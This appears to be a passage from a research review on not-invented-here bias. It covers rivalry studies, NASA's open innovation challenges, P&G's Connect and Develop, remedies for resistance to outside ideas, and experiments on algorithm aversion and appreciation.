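The association between threat and avoidance might have other causes. A colleague who feels threatening may also take credit for other people's work, which would be a sensible reason to avoid them. Feeling threatened by a colleague may not always lead to avoidance, either. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *How different types of envy affect workplace ideas*, the researcher Jungmin Choi points out that envy sometimes motivates people to learn from someone and sometimes makes them want to diminish that person's success.

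The last study offers better evidence that people were protecting themselves. Participants wrote a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation, and then evaluated ideas from insiders or outsiders. The exercise made them less defensive toward inside rivals, more willing to acknowledge those rivals' ideas, and less eager to seek ideas from outside.

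Writing about one's own good qualities provides no information about the quality of someone else's idea, so if it changes how people respond to the idea, their usual response must depend at least partly on something other than its quality. But the result does not show which response was better. People who felt more secure may have judged outside ideas more calmly, or they may have become complacent about a real competitor. A manager who used self-affirmation to get colleagues to share ideas might therefore also make them less attentive to the market. The participants were also answering a survey about how they would spend time and money, where using a rival's idea could not lose them a promotion.

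### Competition pulls one way and fit pulls the other

The fear of being outcompeted makes outside ideas attractive to managers, but they also worry about making those ideas work with what the organization already has. In *The double-edged sword of endorsing external ideas*, the research behind the OBHDP newsletter's account, Hong, Venkataramani and Yang (2025) found that this worry tended to outweigh the fear.

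These two concerns help explain the behaviour at Xerox. Menon and Pfeffer report that Impresse, a competitor, posed many of the same threats to Xerox's divisions as the internal project, Documents.com, so neither was clearly a better fit. But Xerox executives could end Documents.com by ignoring it. They could not stop a competitor that way, so only Impresse gave them a reason to fear doing nothing.

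Sending two people to a demonstration is also much cheaper than rebuilding a product line. Managers may study an outside idea because they fear a competitor, then decide whether to adopt it based on how well they think it would fit. The same company could therefore be fascinated by outside ideas and slow to use them. Fresh Choice did adopt some of Zoopa's practices, but Zoopa had begun as a variation on Fresh Choice, so its ideas probably needed little adaptation.

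### Reconciling the preference with not-invented-here bias

Some of the apparent conflict with earlier research arises because studies define insiders differently. Katz and Allen counted only members of the project group as insiders. Menon and Pfeffer counted everyone in the company, although the people whose ideas lost favour worked in a different unit from the people who judged them. For an executive in a hardware division, Documents.com was also another unit's invention. Managers could therefore favour ideas from their own division, as Reitzig and Sorenson found, and still prefer competitors' ideas to those of other divisions.

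Hussinger and Wastyn found more resistance to competitors' knowledge than to knowledge from other outsiders, such as universities. This looks like a more direct contradiction, but Menon and her co-authors compared competitors with colleagues. Both findings could be true if people resist a rival colleague's knowledge most, a competitor's less and a university's least, though none of these studies compared all three.

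Managers' reactions also depend on whose work the outside idea would replace. The German developers whom Hannen and colleagues describe were responsible for the problems outsiders had offered to solve, so accepting a proposal could have reflected badly on them. The Xerox managers who visited Impresse had not built Documents.com, so recommending Impresse would not have exposed a failure of their own.

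The table uses these results to list conditions under which people seem more likely to reject or overvalue outside knowledge. The entries on rivalry, status and fit draw on the studies above and the earlier cases of rejection. The rejection entries for scarcity and inspection only extend Menon and Pfeffer's reasoning.

| Condition | Rejection is more likely when | Over-valuation is more likely when |
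|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | The outside idea competes with the evaluator's own work | The alternative comes from a rival colleague, and the company fears an outside competitor |
| Status | Using the idea suggests that the evaluator could not solve the problem | Employers reward people for learning from competitors |
| Scarcity | The knowledge is so plentiful that it seems ordinary | The knowledge is rare or expensive to obtain |
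| Ease of inspection | The evaluator sees the outsider's mistakes but not those of the evaluator's own group | The evaluator sees only the outsider's finished product |
| Fit | The idea would require changes to existing systems | The idea resembles what the organization already does, so practical objections do not check the enthusiasm |

Menon and Pfeffer call their research "exploratory and preliminary", and they could not tell whether managers overrated outsiders, underrated colleagues or did both. The conditions can also conflict. An engineer might admire a competitor's design and know that her employer rewards benchmarking, but still resist the design because it would replace her own.

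### A source with no career and no status

An AI research agent cannot compete for promotion with the person who uses its findings. The research on rivalry was about people, so any prediction about AI agents is an inference, and Menon and Pfeffer's two explanations lead to opposite predictions.

If people avoid a colleague's idea mainly because using it would raise a rival's status, they should use an AI agent's findings more readily than equally good findings from that colleague. They would not be following a rival by using the agent's findings, and they would have no competitor to disparage.

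If ease of inspection and scarcity matter more, people will probably undervalue the agent's findings. An agent that runs on the team's own computers can produce many results easily, and the team can read the record of every failed attempt. Its work would look as familiar and flawed as Documents.com did to Xerox executives. No one would fear losing to the agent in the market, the fear that drew attention to Impresse. A reader who sees only a polished final report might instead trust it too much.

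An experiment could separate the two by giving researchers the same finding from either a rival colleague or an agent, with or without the record of failed attempts. The comparison would be harder to interpret in an ordinary laboratory, where a person usually chooses the agent's question and presents its results. If that person competes with the researcher for credit or promotion, using the agent's finding could still lower the researcher's status.

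## How did NASA's space life scientists respond to solutions from outsiders?

Researchers may also reject an outside solution because it threatens their idea of their job, even if no rival gains from it. In 2009 the NASA directorate responsible for astronauts' health began posting its main research problems on public websites, where anyone could try to solve them. Some of its scientists and engineers reorganized their work around the results. Others kept the results out of their work, and most of these took part only for show. *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA* (Lifshitz-Assaf, 2018) attributes the difference to professional identity, meaning how people define themselves through their work. Those who saw themselves as problem solvers felt that outsiders were replacing them, while those who came to see themselves as seekers of solutions did not.

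### Why NASA asked the public

In 2005 the Space Life Sciences Directorate, at Johnson Space Center in Houston, lost 45% of its research and technology budget. It lost staff, contracts and grants as a result, but still had to keep astronauts healthy. Jeff Davis, the unit's director, recalls in CustomerThink's *Frugal Innovation at NASA* thinking that it could not manage by "just doing 45% less". Its leaders published a new strategy in 2007 that relied on outside partners. Davis, Richard and Keeton write in *Open Innovation at NASA* that one aim was to challenge the "not invented here" syndrome.

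The leaders then learned about open innovation, in which an organization publishes a problem and lets anyone propose a solution. Starting in late 2009, they posted 14 problems from 11 research units on three platforms. InnoCentive and TopCoder offer prizes for solutions, and yet2.com looks for organizations that may already have one. The problems included keeping food fresh for years, doing laundry in near-weightlessness and distinguishing Martian life from microbes brought from Earth. About 100 NASA professionals kept working on the same problems with their usual contractors and academic partners.

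NASA's own researchers wrote the problem statements and evaluated the proposals. This makes the case a fairly good test of willingness to use outside solutions, because the people deciding already understood the problem and had specified what they needed.

### What the outsiders sent back

More than 3,000 people from 80 countries worked on the 14 problems and submitted over 300 solutions. NASA's researchers judged that outsiders had fully solved three problems and partly solved six. NASA's usual process produced no major advance on any of them in the same period. However, a NASA research project normally took three to five years and an online challenge three to six months, so a comparison over about a year favours the online challenges.

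The most famous solution came from Bruce Cragin, a retired radio-frequency engineer in New Hampshire. NASA wanted to predict solar particle events, bursts of radiation that can endanger astronauts, between four and 24 hours ahead. According to Lifshitz-Assaf, the best existing algorithms gave one to two hours' notice with 50% accuracy. Cragin used data from ground-based radio equipment instead of satellites and won $30,000 for an algorithm that gave eight hours' notice with 75% accuracy. Lifshitz-Assaf reports that NASA's heliophysicists, who study the Sun, measured 80–85% accuracy when they tested it. NASA's *Success Story* gives the notice as 24 hours instead of eight.

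*Twenty Years of Open Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, claims more than the managers' own review supports when it says the idea let NASA "significantly improve" its predictions. In that review's table of results, Davis and colleagues report that the model was about 95% correct "but with an equally high false alarm rate". If they mean that it warned before 95% of events and also on 95% of quiet days, its warnings were worthless, because they were just as likely when nothing was coming. They do not define the figures, so the model may have been better than that. But forecasters need few false alarms as well as early notice. *A Summary of National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration Space Weather Prediction Center*, by Bain, Steenburgh and colleagues, reports that in the solar cycle that began in late 2008, 24% of the US government's warnings for one class of solar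 protons were false, and the median notice was 88 minutes.

Davis and colleagues also describe what NASA did with other results.

| Problem | What outsiders provided | What NASA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Food packaging | Flexible graphite, proposed by a Russian materials scientist | Bought and tested it, and found that it broke up too easily |
| Exercise machine | A compact mechanism | Added it to the designs under consideration |
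| Lunar medical kit | An algorithm for choosing the contents | Built it into the software that plans medical supplies |
| Bone imaging | Methods new to NASA | Started a pilot study on sheep |
| Water disinfection | An overview of existing technology | Concluded that NASA needed to develop its own |

Only the medical-kit algorithm clearly went into use. The food team gave the outsider's graphite idea a fair hearing and dropped it for a good reason, so a count of adopted solutions would be a poor measure of openness.

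### Three years of observation

Lifshitz-Assaf followed the directorate from 2009 to 2012, before, during and after the experiment. For two years she spent an average of one week there every other month and joined meetings remotely in between. She collected data on 98 R&D professionals in 28 units and conducted 104 interviews, including 87 formal ones with 70 people. She also read 94 project documents and 25 presentations to see whether outside knowledge had entered the work.

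The documents mattered because people's public statements were misleading. Several researchers who at first seemed to have adopted open innovation turned out not to have changed anything.

### Four responses

When managers presented the results and asked for new problems to post, many researchers reacted angrily. One leading scientist called open innovation "quite a slap in the face". The organizer recalled people asking, "You want me to tell you what I can't solve?" Other researchers praised the results and criticized their colleagues' fear, and people from the same laboratory argued with each other.

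In private meetings, the researchers mostly raised legal, technical and purchasing concerns. Managers quickly dealt with these, but the resistance remained, which is one sign that people are unwilling rather than unable to use outside work.

Over the next two years Lifshitz-Assaf saw four patterns. The remaining 24% of the researchers had little to do with the experiment.

| Response | Share | Their own problems and data | Outside solutions |
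|---|---|---|---|
| Full dismantling | 13% | Opened almost everything to the public | Tested and used them |
| Perforating | 30% | Opened projects at chosen stages | Tested and used them |
| Feigned perforating | 22% | Offered only minor projects | Set them aside |
| Fencing | 11% | Offered nothing | Refused to test them |

The researchers who feigned participation ran challenges and praised open innovation in public. In one of their laboratories, other members had never heard of it, although their lead scientists were finding relevant solutions through it. Another lead scientist could not remember where he had put a solution. A manager who counted everyone taking part as an adopter would have put adoption at 65%, when the true figure was 43%.

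The scientists who guarded their work from outsiders were open about it. Some dismissed the solar result as "a heliophysics-specific thing", and one replied to a whole mailing list, calling its messages spam. Peter, a lead scientist, warned of having to find a needle in a haystack, but when Lifshitz-Assaf asked how many solutions he had evaluated, he said six or seven.

Peter's worry was reasonable in general. In a later challenge, NASA looked for ways to measure pressure inside the skull without surgery. InnoCentive received 638 proposals, and NASA ended up with two promising new ones. But InnoCentive's staff had already rejected 581, which left NASA with 57 to consider.

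### Problem solvers and solution seekers

NASA's space life scientists had used outside knowledge for years. They read papers, went to conferences and developed medical devices with university scientists, so a general dislike of outsiders does not explain their anger. When they collaborated, they chose their partners and helped solve the problem, whereas on the open innovation platforms they only described a problem for strangers to solve.

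The scientists valued solving hard problems more than anything else about the job. The laboratories' bulletin boards displayed papers with the NASA authors' names highlighted, and staff wore T-shirts that read "I am an innovator". Several told Lifshitz-Assaf that they could have earned more elsewhere but had come to NASA to innovate. One biomedical engineer said that asking the public for a solution was "like cheating". Another researcher said the platforms made them wonder, "what value am I?"

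Other researchers began to argue that getting an answer mattered more than who found it. In one meeting a respected lead scientist told her colleagues, "You are the solution seeker!" Many of them adopted the name. Lifshitz-Assaf describes this as a shift of attention from how they worked to why. A researcher whose purpose is to get astronauts to Mars safely can welcome a stranger's solution, which would be a loss to someone whose purpose is to solve the problem personally.

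This is a real example of what Antons and Piller describe as protecting self-esteem. It differs from the rivalry that Menon and Pfeffer studied, because a retired engineer in New Hampshire was not competing with anyone at NASA for promotion. An AI research agent could threaten safety researchers in a similar way if it took over the part of the job they most value.

Lifshitz-Assaf found that age, gender, education, rank, research unit, publications, success in finding solutions and time at the organization, which averaged 13 years, did not explain why some people opened their work and others protected it. Those who opened up were more likely to have moved between projects, units and disciplines. She suggests that they were less attached to any one way of working because they had already changed it several times. They may also have had more absorptive capacity, since experience in several fields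 makes it easier to judge a solution from another, or they may have liked novelty.

### How daily work changed

The researchers who opened their work to outsiders reversed the usual order of a project by posting the problem first and starting internal development only if nobody outside had a solution. As a result, several important projects never reached NASA's own laboratories. The researchers put outside solutions through the same quality tests as their own. One engineer turned down a "rest" device as a neat gadget that did not meet her need, but wanted a "sleep" device that did. Project managers also built a tool for choosing how open each stage of a project should be.

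The scientists who fully dismantled their boundaries also published medical data in a form that protected privacy and turned internal software projects into open-source ones, which required new legal and purchasing procedures. One group replaced its internal documents with a wiki that anyone outside NASA could read. Some let outsiders help choose among the solutions, because they expected their own bias to return at that stage.

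In 2012 NASA urgently needed a device to monitor a health risk to the space station's crew. The engineer responsible spent a weekend searching online and found a physician on YouTube who had built one in his garage. She had it shipped and tested, and it was suitable. Her colleagues retold the story with her as the hero, although she had not invented the device.

### Did identity cause the difference?

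The study covers one organization and did not randomly assign researchers to see themselves as solution seekers. Lifshitz-Assaf inferred their identities from what they said and did. A researcher who says "you should not care" where a solution comes from is describing both her identity and her attitude to outside solutions, so the two are bound to be correlated.

Changes in behaviour could also have led to changes in identity. Suppose an engineer tries a platform because her manager insists, finds something useful and wins praise for it. She may then start calling herself a solution seeker to make sense of what she did. Lifshitz-Assaf writes that identity and working practices were "mutually reinforcing", and in her dissertation, *Shifting Loci of Innovation* (2014), that they "co-evolved". Success on the platforms did not predict people's responses, which is some evidence against this explanation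 but does not settle which came first. NASA could have tested this by introducing the idea of the solution seeker in a randomly chosen half of its units and comparing how the two halves handled outside solutions.

Another possible cause is that staff feared for their jobs. Davis and colleagues report that many project leaders thought the directorate might outsource their work. They call this fear inaccurate, but it was understandable because the directorate had lost staff after a budget cut. Reassurance about jobs would address that fear without changing anyone's identity. Credit mattered too, since the press celebrated the outside winners and ignored the NASA staff who had posed the problems. The directorate responded by holding award ceremonies for those staff. Lifshitz-Assaf, Tushman and Lakhani's *A Study of NASA Scientists Shows How to Overcome Barriers* (2018) likewise advises managers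 to reward people for finding solutions.

These explanations could all be true even if the rejected solutions were bad. No independent experts rated the solutions blind, so we don't know how much the researchers undervalued them, if at all. But researchers who didn't test a solution could not have been responding to how well it worked. Some of the researchers who welcomed outside solutions may have made the opposite mistake when they stopped trying to solve problems themselves. If Cohen and Levinthal are right that a group needs to do its own research to use other people's, this could eventually make them worse at judging the solutions they found.

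### Did the practice last?

NASA kept the platforms. NASA says it set up the Center of Excellence for Collaborative Innovation in November 2011, at the White House's request, to help other agencies run challenges. By October 2014 the centre had worked with 16 of them. NASA's *About Prizes, Challenges, and Crowdsourcing* cites a policy directive that defines such competitions. NASA has since invited the public to contribute to its Moon to Mars planning.

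It is less clear how far individual researchers changed. Davis and colleagues describe a web guide that helps staff choose between open challenges, grants and contracts. In early trials, 62% of users thought they would probably use it, but this doesn't show how many later did. In *Strategic Innovation at NASA*, Keeton, Richard and Davis credit the guide with increasing the use of new methods, but they helped create it. Around 2018 Steve Rader, the centre's deputy manager, wrote that getting large organizations to adopt these tools was hard and that it felt as if his team was "still just getting started".

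NASA@work, the internal version of the platform, lets employees solve one another's problems. It had over 13,000 registered members by late 2014, but only a little over 700 had submitted a solution or joined a discussion. NASA (2019) reports more than 160 internal challenges, of which 14% solved the problem, 24% brought a significant advance and 53% an incremental one. Staff had implemented or planned to implement 88% of the solutions, but the report does not separate the two. These solutions came from NASA's own workforce, not from outsiders like Cragin.

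## What has reduced the resistance in companies?

Companies have tried many ways to make employees more willing to use outside ideas, including awards, job rotation and rules about where to look for ideas first. Executives often say these methods worked, but researchers have tested only a few of them, mostly with surveys that cannot show cause and effect. The best-known programme is Connect and Develop at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the American consumer goods company.

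### Connect and Develop

P&G relied almost entirely on its own laboratories until A.G. Lafley became chief executive in 2000. By then, research costs were rising without a rise in research productivity. Lafley set a target of getting half of the company's innovations from outside, up from about 15%. Larry Huston, who designed the programme, described the change as a move from "not used if not invented here" to "re-applied with pride", according to MarketingProfs' *MPlanet 2006 What Keeps P&G's Larry Huston Up at Night* (2006).

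P&G started its search for outside ideas from its own needs. Ed Getty, a research fellow at the company, explained in NASA Tech Briefs in December 2007 that employees known as technology entrepreneurs met business leaders each year to agree on their ten most important needs. The technology entrepreneurs then looked for solutions through regional hubs in Asia, Europe and the Americas, a private network of selected suppliers, and several open networks. Inventors could also submit ideas through a website.

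In Knowledge at Wharton's *Innovation Networks Looking for Ideas Outside the Company*, Huston describes how a company can turn a need into a question that outsiders can answer. A flushable nappy, for example, has to hold liquid and dissolve in it. He advises splitting such a problem into parts and writing a brief of two or three pages on each. Because industries use different words for the same science, the company might express 30 or 40 technical terms in 300 or 400 ways. Rewording the terms replaces some of the translation that gatekeepers otherwise do. Huston also warns that if a company asks too many people, the replies will exceed its absorptive capacity.

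P&G also changed its rewards and the order in which its research staff work. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the company gives the same rewards for outside innovations as for its own, and created an award called Proudly Found Elsewhere. It also rewards speed, which usually favours ideas that already exist. Research staff look for related work elsewhere in the company, then outside it, and consider inventing something only if both searches fail.

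Pringles Prints, a range of crisps with printing on them, came out of this process. P&G's European network found a professor in Bologna who had developed a suitable ink-jet method, and the company launched the product in less than a year. The Indian publisher IUP says this would previously have taken more than two years. That is an estimate based on the company's usual pace, since no second team tried to develop the printing in-house. The example is better evidence that P&G searched well than that resistance fell, because its developers may have had no method of their own to defend.

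### What the company's figures show

Getty reports that more than 35% of P&G's products on the market had "some component" of Connect and Develop by 2006, and more than 50% by late 2007. In *P&G's Innovation Culture* (strategy+business, 2008), Lafley reports that the commercial success rate of new products rose from 15–20% in 2000 to 50–60%. P&G's research spending fell from about 4.5% of sales in the late 1990s to 2.8% in 2007.

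P&G reported these figures itself, and there was no comparison group. Getty's figures count a product with one small outside component the same as one that came entirely from outside. Research spending also fell only as a share of sales. At the start of the decade, 4.5% of P&G's $39 billion in sales would have been about $1.8 billion, and in 2007 the company spent $2.1 billion. Sales grew faster than spending, partly because P&G had bought other companies.

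Lafley made many other changes during the same years. He sold most of the food and drink businesses, moved managers between functions and countries, and hired experienced designers from other companies. He also writes that P&G tried to "ease out" people who did not want to share or learn. If some of them had been blocking outside ideas, their departure could have reduced resistance without making anyone who stayed more open.

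P&G was still selective about outside ideas. Its external business development group reviewed more than 1,000 in one year, and the company tended to act on 5–7% of them. Without independent ratings of the ideas, we can't tell whether this rate reflects sensible selection or remaining bias.

Connect and Develop was still running in about 2014, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Procter & Gamble Uses External Ideas For Internal Innovation*. From 2016, P&G reworked its innovation practices again, replacing ones that Day and Shea (2021) describe as slow-paced and cautious in *Innovating how innovation works at Procter & Gamble*. The wider culture of innovation that Lafley described may therefore not have lasted, though Connect and Develop itself did not necessarily fail.

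### Changing the attitude or limiting its effects

Hannen and colleagues divide remedies into two kinds. Direct countermeasures are meant to change or prevent a negative attitude toward outside knowledge, for example by telling engineers about successful collaborations. Indirect countermeasures are meant to weaken the attitude's effect on behaviour without changing the attitude itself. For example, a manager might ask an independent expert to check a project so that a sceptical engineer's opinion has less influence on the decision.

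Hannen and colleagues interviewed 32 R&D professionals and held three six-hour focus groups with senior managers from six large German companies. All 32 interviewees remembered at least one case in which not-invented-here bias had harmed their organization. Between them, the interviewees had used 13 countermeasures against it.

Hannen and colleagues matched each countermeasure to one or more of four stages of learning. Suppose a manufacturer that has always welded metal parts could use a new adhesive instead. First someone has to notice the adhesive, then people have to judge what it could do for the company, then other teams and factories have to adopt it, and finally the company has to make it part of its standard processes. Bias at the first stage may do the most damage, because an idea that nobody notices never reaches the later stages.

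| Countermeasure | Interviewees who used it (of 32) | Type | Stages it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| More contact, such as frequent meetings | 32 | Direct | Judging, spreading |
| A more open climate for new ideas | 27 | Direct | All four |
| Clear goals and responsibilities | 25 | Direct | Spreading, making routine |
| Persuasion, such as success stories | 24 | Direct | Noticing, judging |
| Incentives or authority | 18 | Direct | Spreading, making routine |
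| Outside experts who check the project | 14 | Indirect | Judging, spreading |
| Checklists and idea rankings | 13 | Direct | Judging, spreading, making routine |
| Boundary spanners who promote outside knowledge | 12 | Indirect | Judging, spreading |
| Open innovation, such as prize competitions | 10 | Direct | Spreading, making routine |
| Staff rotation | 9 | Direct | Spreading |
| Teaching staff about the bias | 8 | Direct | Judging |
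| Learning from colleagues as role models | 7 | Direct | All four |
| Control of information about the source | 5 | Indirect | Judging, spreading |

The table shows how common each measure was, not how well it worked. Hannen and colleagues assigned the measures to stages by discussion among themselves and did not test whether any of the 13 worked at its stage. Meetings were the most common measure, but people often considered them a superficial way to change behaviour. Only three measures target the noticing stage, and all three are slow attempts to change attitudes or culture.

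Some of the classifications are debatable. Hannen and colleagues count bonuses and checklists as direct, though either can change what an engineer does without changing her opinion of outsiders.

Controlling information, the least common measure, is the most similar to the experiments that hid who had proposed an idea. One interviewee's company delayed giving details about a source that was likely to cause conflict. This could prevent an unfair rejection, but it could also hide a good reason for doubt, such as a supplier's record of faulty parts.

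### Taking the outsider's perspective

Hannen and colleagues then studied perspective taking, an indirect measure that companies were not yet using widely. It means trying to see a situation as another person sees it. Their survey of 565 R&D projects had linked negative opinions of an outside partner's information to less use of it. In the same survey, they asked respondents how often they had tried to see things as the partner did.

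The link was weaker among people who often took the partner's perspective. The table shows the size of the difference, calculated from the reported regression coefficients. Zero is an average respondent's use of outside knowledge, and "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Opinion of the partner's information | Low perspective taking | High perspective taking |
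|---|---|---|
| More favourable than average | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Less favourable than average | −0.68 | 0.01 |

The gap in use of outside knowledge between people with favourable and unfavourable opinions is about 0.86 at low perspective taking and 0.50 at high. So even when both groups often took the partner's perspective, people with unfavourable opinions used much less outside knowledge. Hannen and colleagues conclude that perspective taking brings people with the bias up to a level "comparable" to people without it, which is true if the comparison is with the average respondent.

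Hannen and colleagues did not ask anyone to start taking a partner's perspective, so their survey cannot show that doing so would help. People who got on well with a partner may have thought more about its point of view and also used more of its work. The researchers also estimated how far perspective taking reduced the indirect harm to project success. The estimate was 0.020, with a confidence interval from 0.0004 to 0.0389, which only just excludes zero.

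The measure of bias is a bigger problem. Respondents rated qualities such as the trustworthiness of the information they had received, and a low rating could be accurate rather than biased. In that case, perspective taking would be associated with greater use of poor information.

Few respondents had strongly negative opinions in any case. Hannen and colleagues invited people who had themselves submitted solutions to other organizations' problems, and 12% of those they reached took part. The average rating was 2.23 on a scale where 1 was the most favourable and 4 was neutral, and only 56 of the 565 projects scored well on the unfavourable side of neutral. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East makes the bias sound much more common by reporting that only 16% of the projects were "entirely unaffected" by it.

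Perspective taking is at least easy to try. Hannen and colleagues suggest asking how the outsider developed a solution, why they shared it and why they thought it would be valuable. Learning how the solution was developed could also expose a real weakness, so a group might judge the work more accurately even if it did not use more of it.

### Incentives, rotation and early involvement

Employees get less credit for using outside work, which gives them a good reason to reject it. Rewards can remove that reason. Huawei, for example, links its engineers' appraisals to the results of outside collaborations. But most of the evidence is company examples like this one. The University of Cambridge Institute for Manufacturing's *How to implement open innovation* (2009), which drew on interviews and workshops with 36 companies, recommends suitable rewards but warns that targets are not always the best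 approach. It also assumed from the start that open innovation was beneficial.

A target for using outside solutions can encourage token use, as when some NASA scientists ran public challenges and then set the solutions aside. A bonus for outside solutions could also lead people to choose a worse one. Equal credit for inside and outside solutions seems safer, since it removes the penalty for using outside work without favouring it. None of these policies would help a group that lacks the skills to use outside work, which was the largest barrier in Szulanski's study of transfers.

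Some indirect evidence supports staff rotation. Long-tenured groups received lower ratings at the facility Katz and Allen studied, and the NASA scientists who opened up their work were more likely to have moved between projects and disciplines. Neither study assigned people to move, so scientists who were already more open may have been more likely to choose to move. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls rotation "highly effective" but gives only examples, such as the ten BMW employees who transfer to the company's California technology office each year.

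Hannen and colleagues doubt that the effects of rotation carry over between settings. Moving engineers between two departments may improve relations between those departments without making anyone more open to a supplier's ideas. Frequent moves could also leave a team without a gatekeeper, since every gatekeeper at the facility Katz and Tushman studied had been in the same group for at least two years.

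Early involvement gives employees a say in which problems outsiders work on and how to judge the results. Clagett's thesis named a lack of such opportunities as a cause of the bias, and the Cambridge study recommends involving people in decisions. But NASA's researchers wrote the problem statements and evaluated the proposals, and many still resisted. *How to Make Open Innovation Work Better* (Chesbrough and Bez, 2026) describes a similar case at Intel, where business units could take part but had neither the time nor an incentive. Involvement may make outside work more relevant, but it does not seem to be enough by itself to overcome resistance.

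Hannen and colleagues summarize slightly better evidence on culture and training. Herzog and Leker (2010) surveyed 109 employees in three units of a chemical company. Negative attitudes averaged 2.42 out of 7 where the culture favoured open innovation and 3.7 where it did not. The difference is large, but people who like working with outsiders may choose the more open units.

Burcharth and colleagues (2014) studied 331 Danish manufacturers and found that negative attitudes toward outside ideas did less to reduce the use of those ideas in firms that trained their staff more. Training was barely related to the attitudes themselves, with a correlation of −.13, or less than 2% of the variation. If training caused the difference, it worked mainly by limiting the effect of the attitudes, which would make it an indirect countermeasure.

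### Letting a competitor try it first

The Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica found another way to get its business units to reconsider outside ideas. Its investment arm, Wayra, had backed about 400 start-ups, but very few units worked with them. Managers worried that a start-up might fail or that its product would be unreliable.

Chesbrough and Bez describe a three-step routine that Telefónica developed with other telecommunications companies. Telefónica referred unused start-ups to these companies, monitored what happened, and passed the results back to its own business units. One unit had hesitated for 18 months over a Spanish AI start-up. After Vodafone signed a large contract with the start-up, the unit signed one too.

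Telefónica's innovation staff had first hoped to embarrass colleagues who rejected a start-up by showing that a competitor could work with it. Embarrassment alone seldom worked. Managers changed their minds when they saw evidence that the product worked at scale and that the start-up did not depend on a single customer. A failed project was also less of a threat to their reputations if competitors had made the same choice.

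Chesbrough and Bez attribute the original rejections to a bias caused by missing information, but much of the doubt may have been warranted. A young company with no finished product might fail, and a contract with Vodafone makes that less likely. An unbiased manager could therefore have rejected the start-up at first and accepted it later. Some managers may also have overcorrected, following a competitor for fear of being late. The study relies on 27 interviews, 13 of them with Telefónica's director of partnerships, and does not compare the start-ups Telefónica referred with those it did not.

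### A field experiment with generative AI

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in Organization Science, describes an experiment at P&G that tested whether generative AI could help professionals work beyond their own specialty. The 791 participants spent a day developing solutions to real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from a commercial function such as marketing.

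Without AI, R&D staff tended to propose more technical solutions and commercial staff more commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used AI. People working alone with AI matched the quality of pairs without it, and AI users reported more positive emotions. Because assignment was random, these results are much better evidence of cause and effect than the survey results on perspective taking or training.

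But the experiment did not measure resistance to outside ideas. The researchers decided who would use AI, so the results do not show who would have chosen to use it. They also did not attribute the same idea to different sources to test whether the source affected people's judgement. An R&D specialist might include marketing ideas from an AI system in a proposal and still dismiss the same ideas from the marketing department. The balance in her proposal may also have come from the AI's text rather than from a change in her view of commercial knowledge.

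The benefit came mainly from better ideas rather than better selection among them. But not-invented-here bias can do much of its harm when people choose which ideas to adopt, as may have happened when German developers turned down every outside proposal. A company could therefore give its staff AI systems, receive better and more balanced proposals, and still reject the good ones that came from outside.

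## Do experts discount advice because it comes from an algorithm?

The P&G experiment left open whether people judge the same idea differently when it comes from a machine. Psychologists have tested this with numerical advice. Lay people often give more weight to a number if they think an algorithm produced it, but many abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In one direct test, experts gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, so they may not have discounted the algorithm's advice because of its source.

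### People who saw the algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants, mostly students and online workers, not experts. In these studies, an algorithm is any formula or statistical model that makes predictions from data.

In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers. They used application data to predict real MBA students' percentile ranks among their classmates. A statistical model did the same. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch the model make 15 predictions, make 15 themselves, do both or do neither. All but the last group learned the right answer after each prediction. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus in ten further rounds, which paid $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

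The model predicted more accurately than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better. Yet these participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

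The size of this effect varied. The correlation between seeing both perform and choosing the model, calculated from the reported tests, was −.38 in the first study and between −.12 and −.23 in the three others that compared these groups. The effect was weakest in the airline studies, where the model's lead was largest. This may be because people noticed the larger lead, but the participants in those studies also came from a different source.

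Participants in the first study also estimated how often each set of predictions would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. The actual rates below are calculated from the average bonus each set would have earned.

| Source of predictions | Expected by people who had seen neither perform | Expected by people who had seen both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| The participant | 37% | 32% | 14% |

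People's loss of confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes was partly warranted, because their opinion of it became more accurate. But they erred in comparing it with themselves. People who had seen both make forecasts still expected the model to do slightly better on average, yet most bet on themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster also chose the human.

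Participants thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This could justify preferring a person to a fixed formula, but not in this study, because nobody received feedback during the ten paid rounds.

### The same advice with a different label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants the same advice and varied only its stated source. They made an estimate, saw the advice and then made a final estimate. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0% (ignoring it) to 100% (adopting it completely). The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation. The value for songs is calculated from the reported test.

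| Task | Participants | Weight on "human" advice | Weight on "algorithm" advice | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 30% | 45% | 0.42 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 21% | 37% | 0.76 |
| Predict whether someone would like a potential date | 286 | 26% | 38% | 0.44 |
| Guess the weight again, with one person as the human adviser | 102 | 35% | 50% | 0.44 |

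Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision-making, to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice, but people gave it about 11 points less.

Research reports contain arguments as well as numbers, so an older experiment cited by Logg and colleagues is also relevant. Dijkstra and colleagues (1998) gave people logic problems with an argument for an answer, and people agreed with the same argument more when it came from an "expert system" than from a "human". Dijkstra (1999) found that this preference persisted even after people saw the system err.

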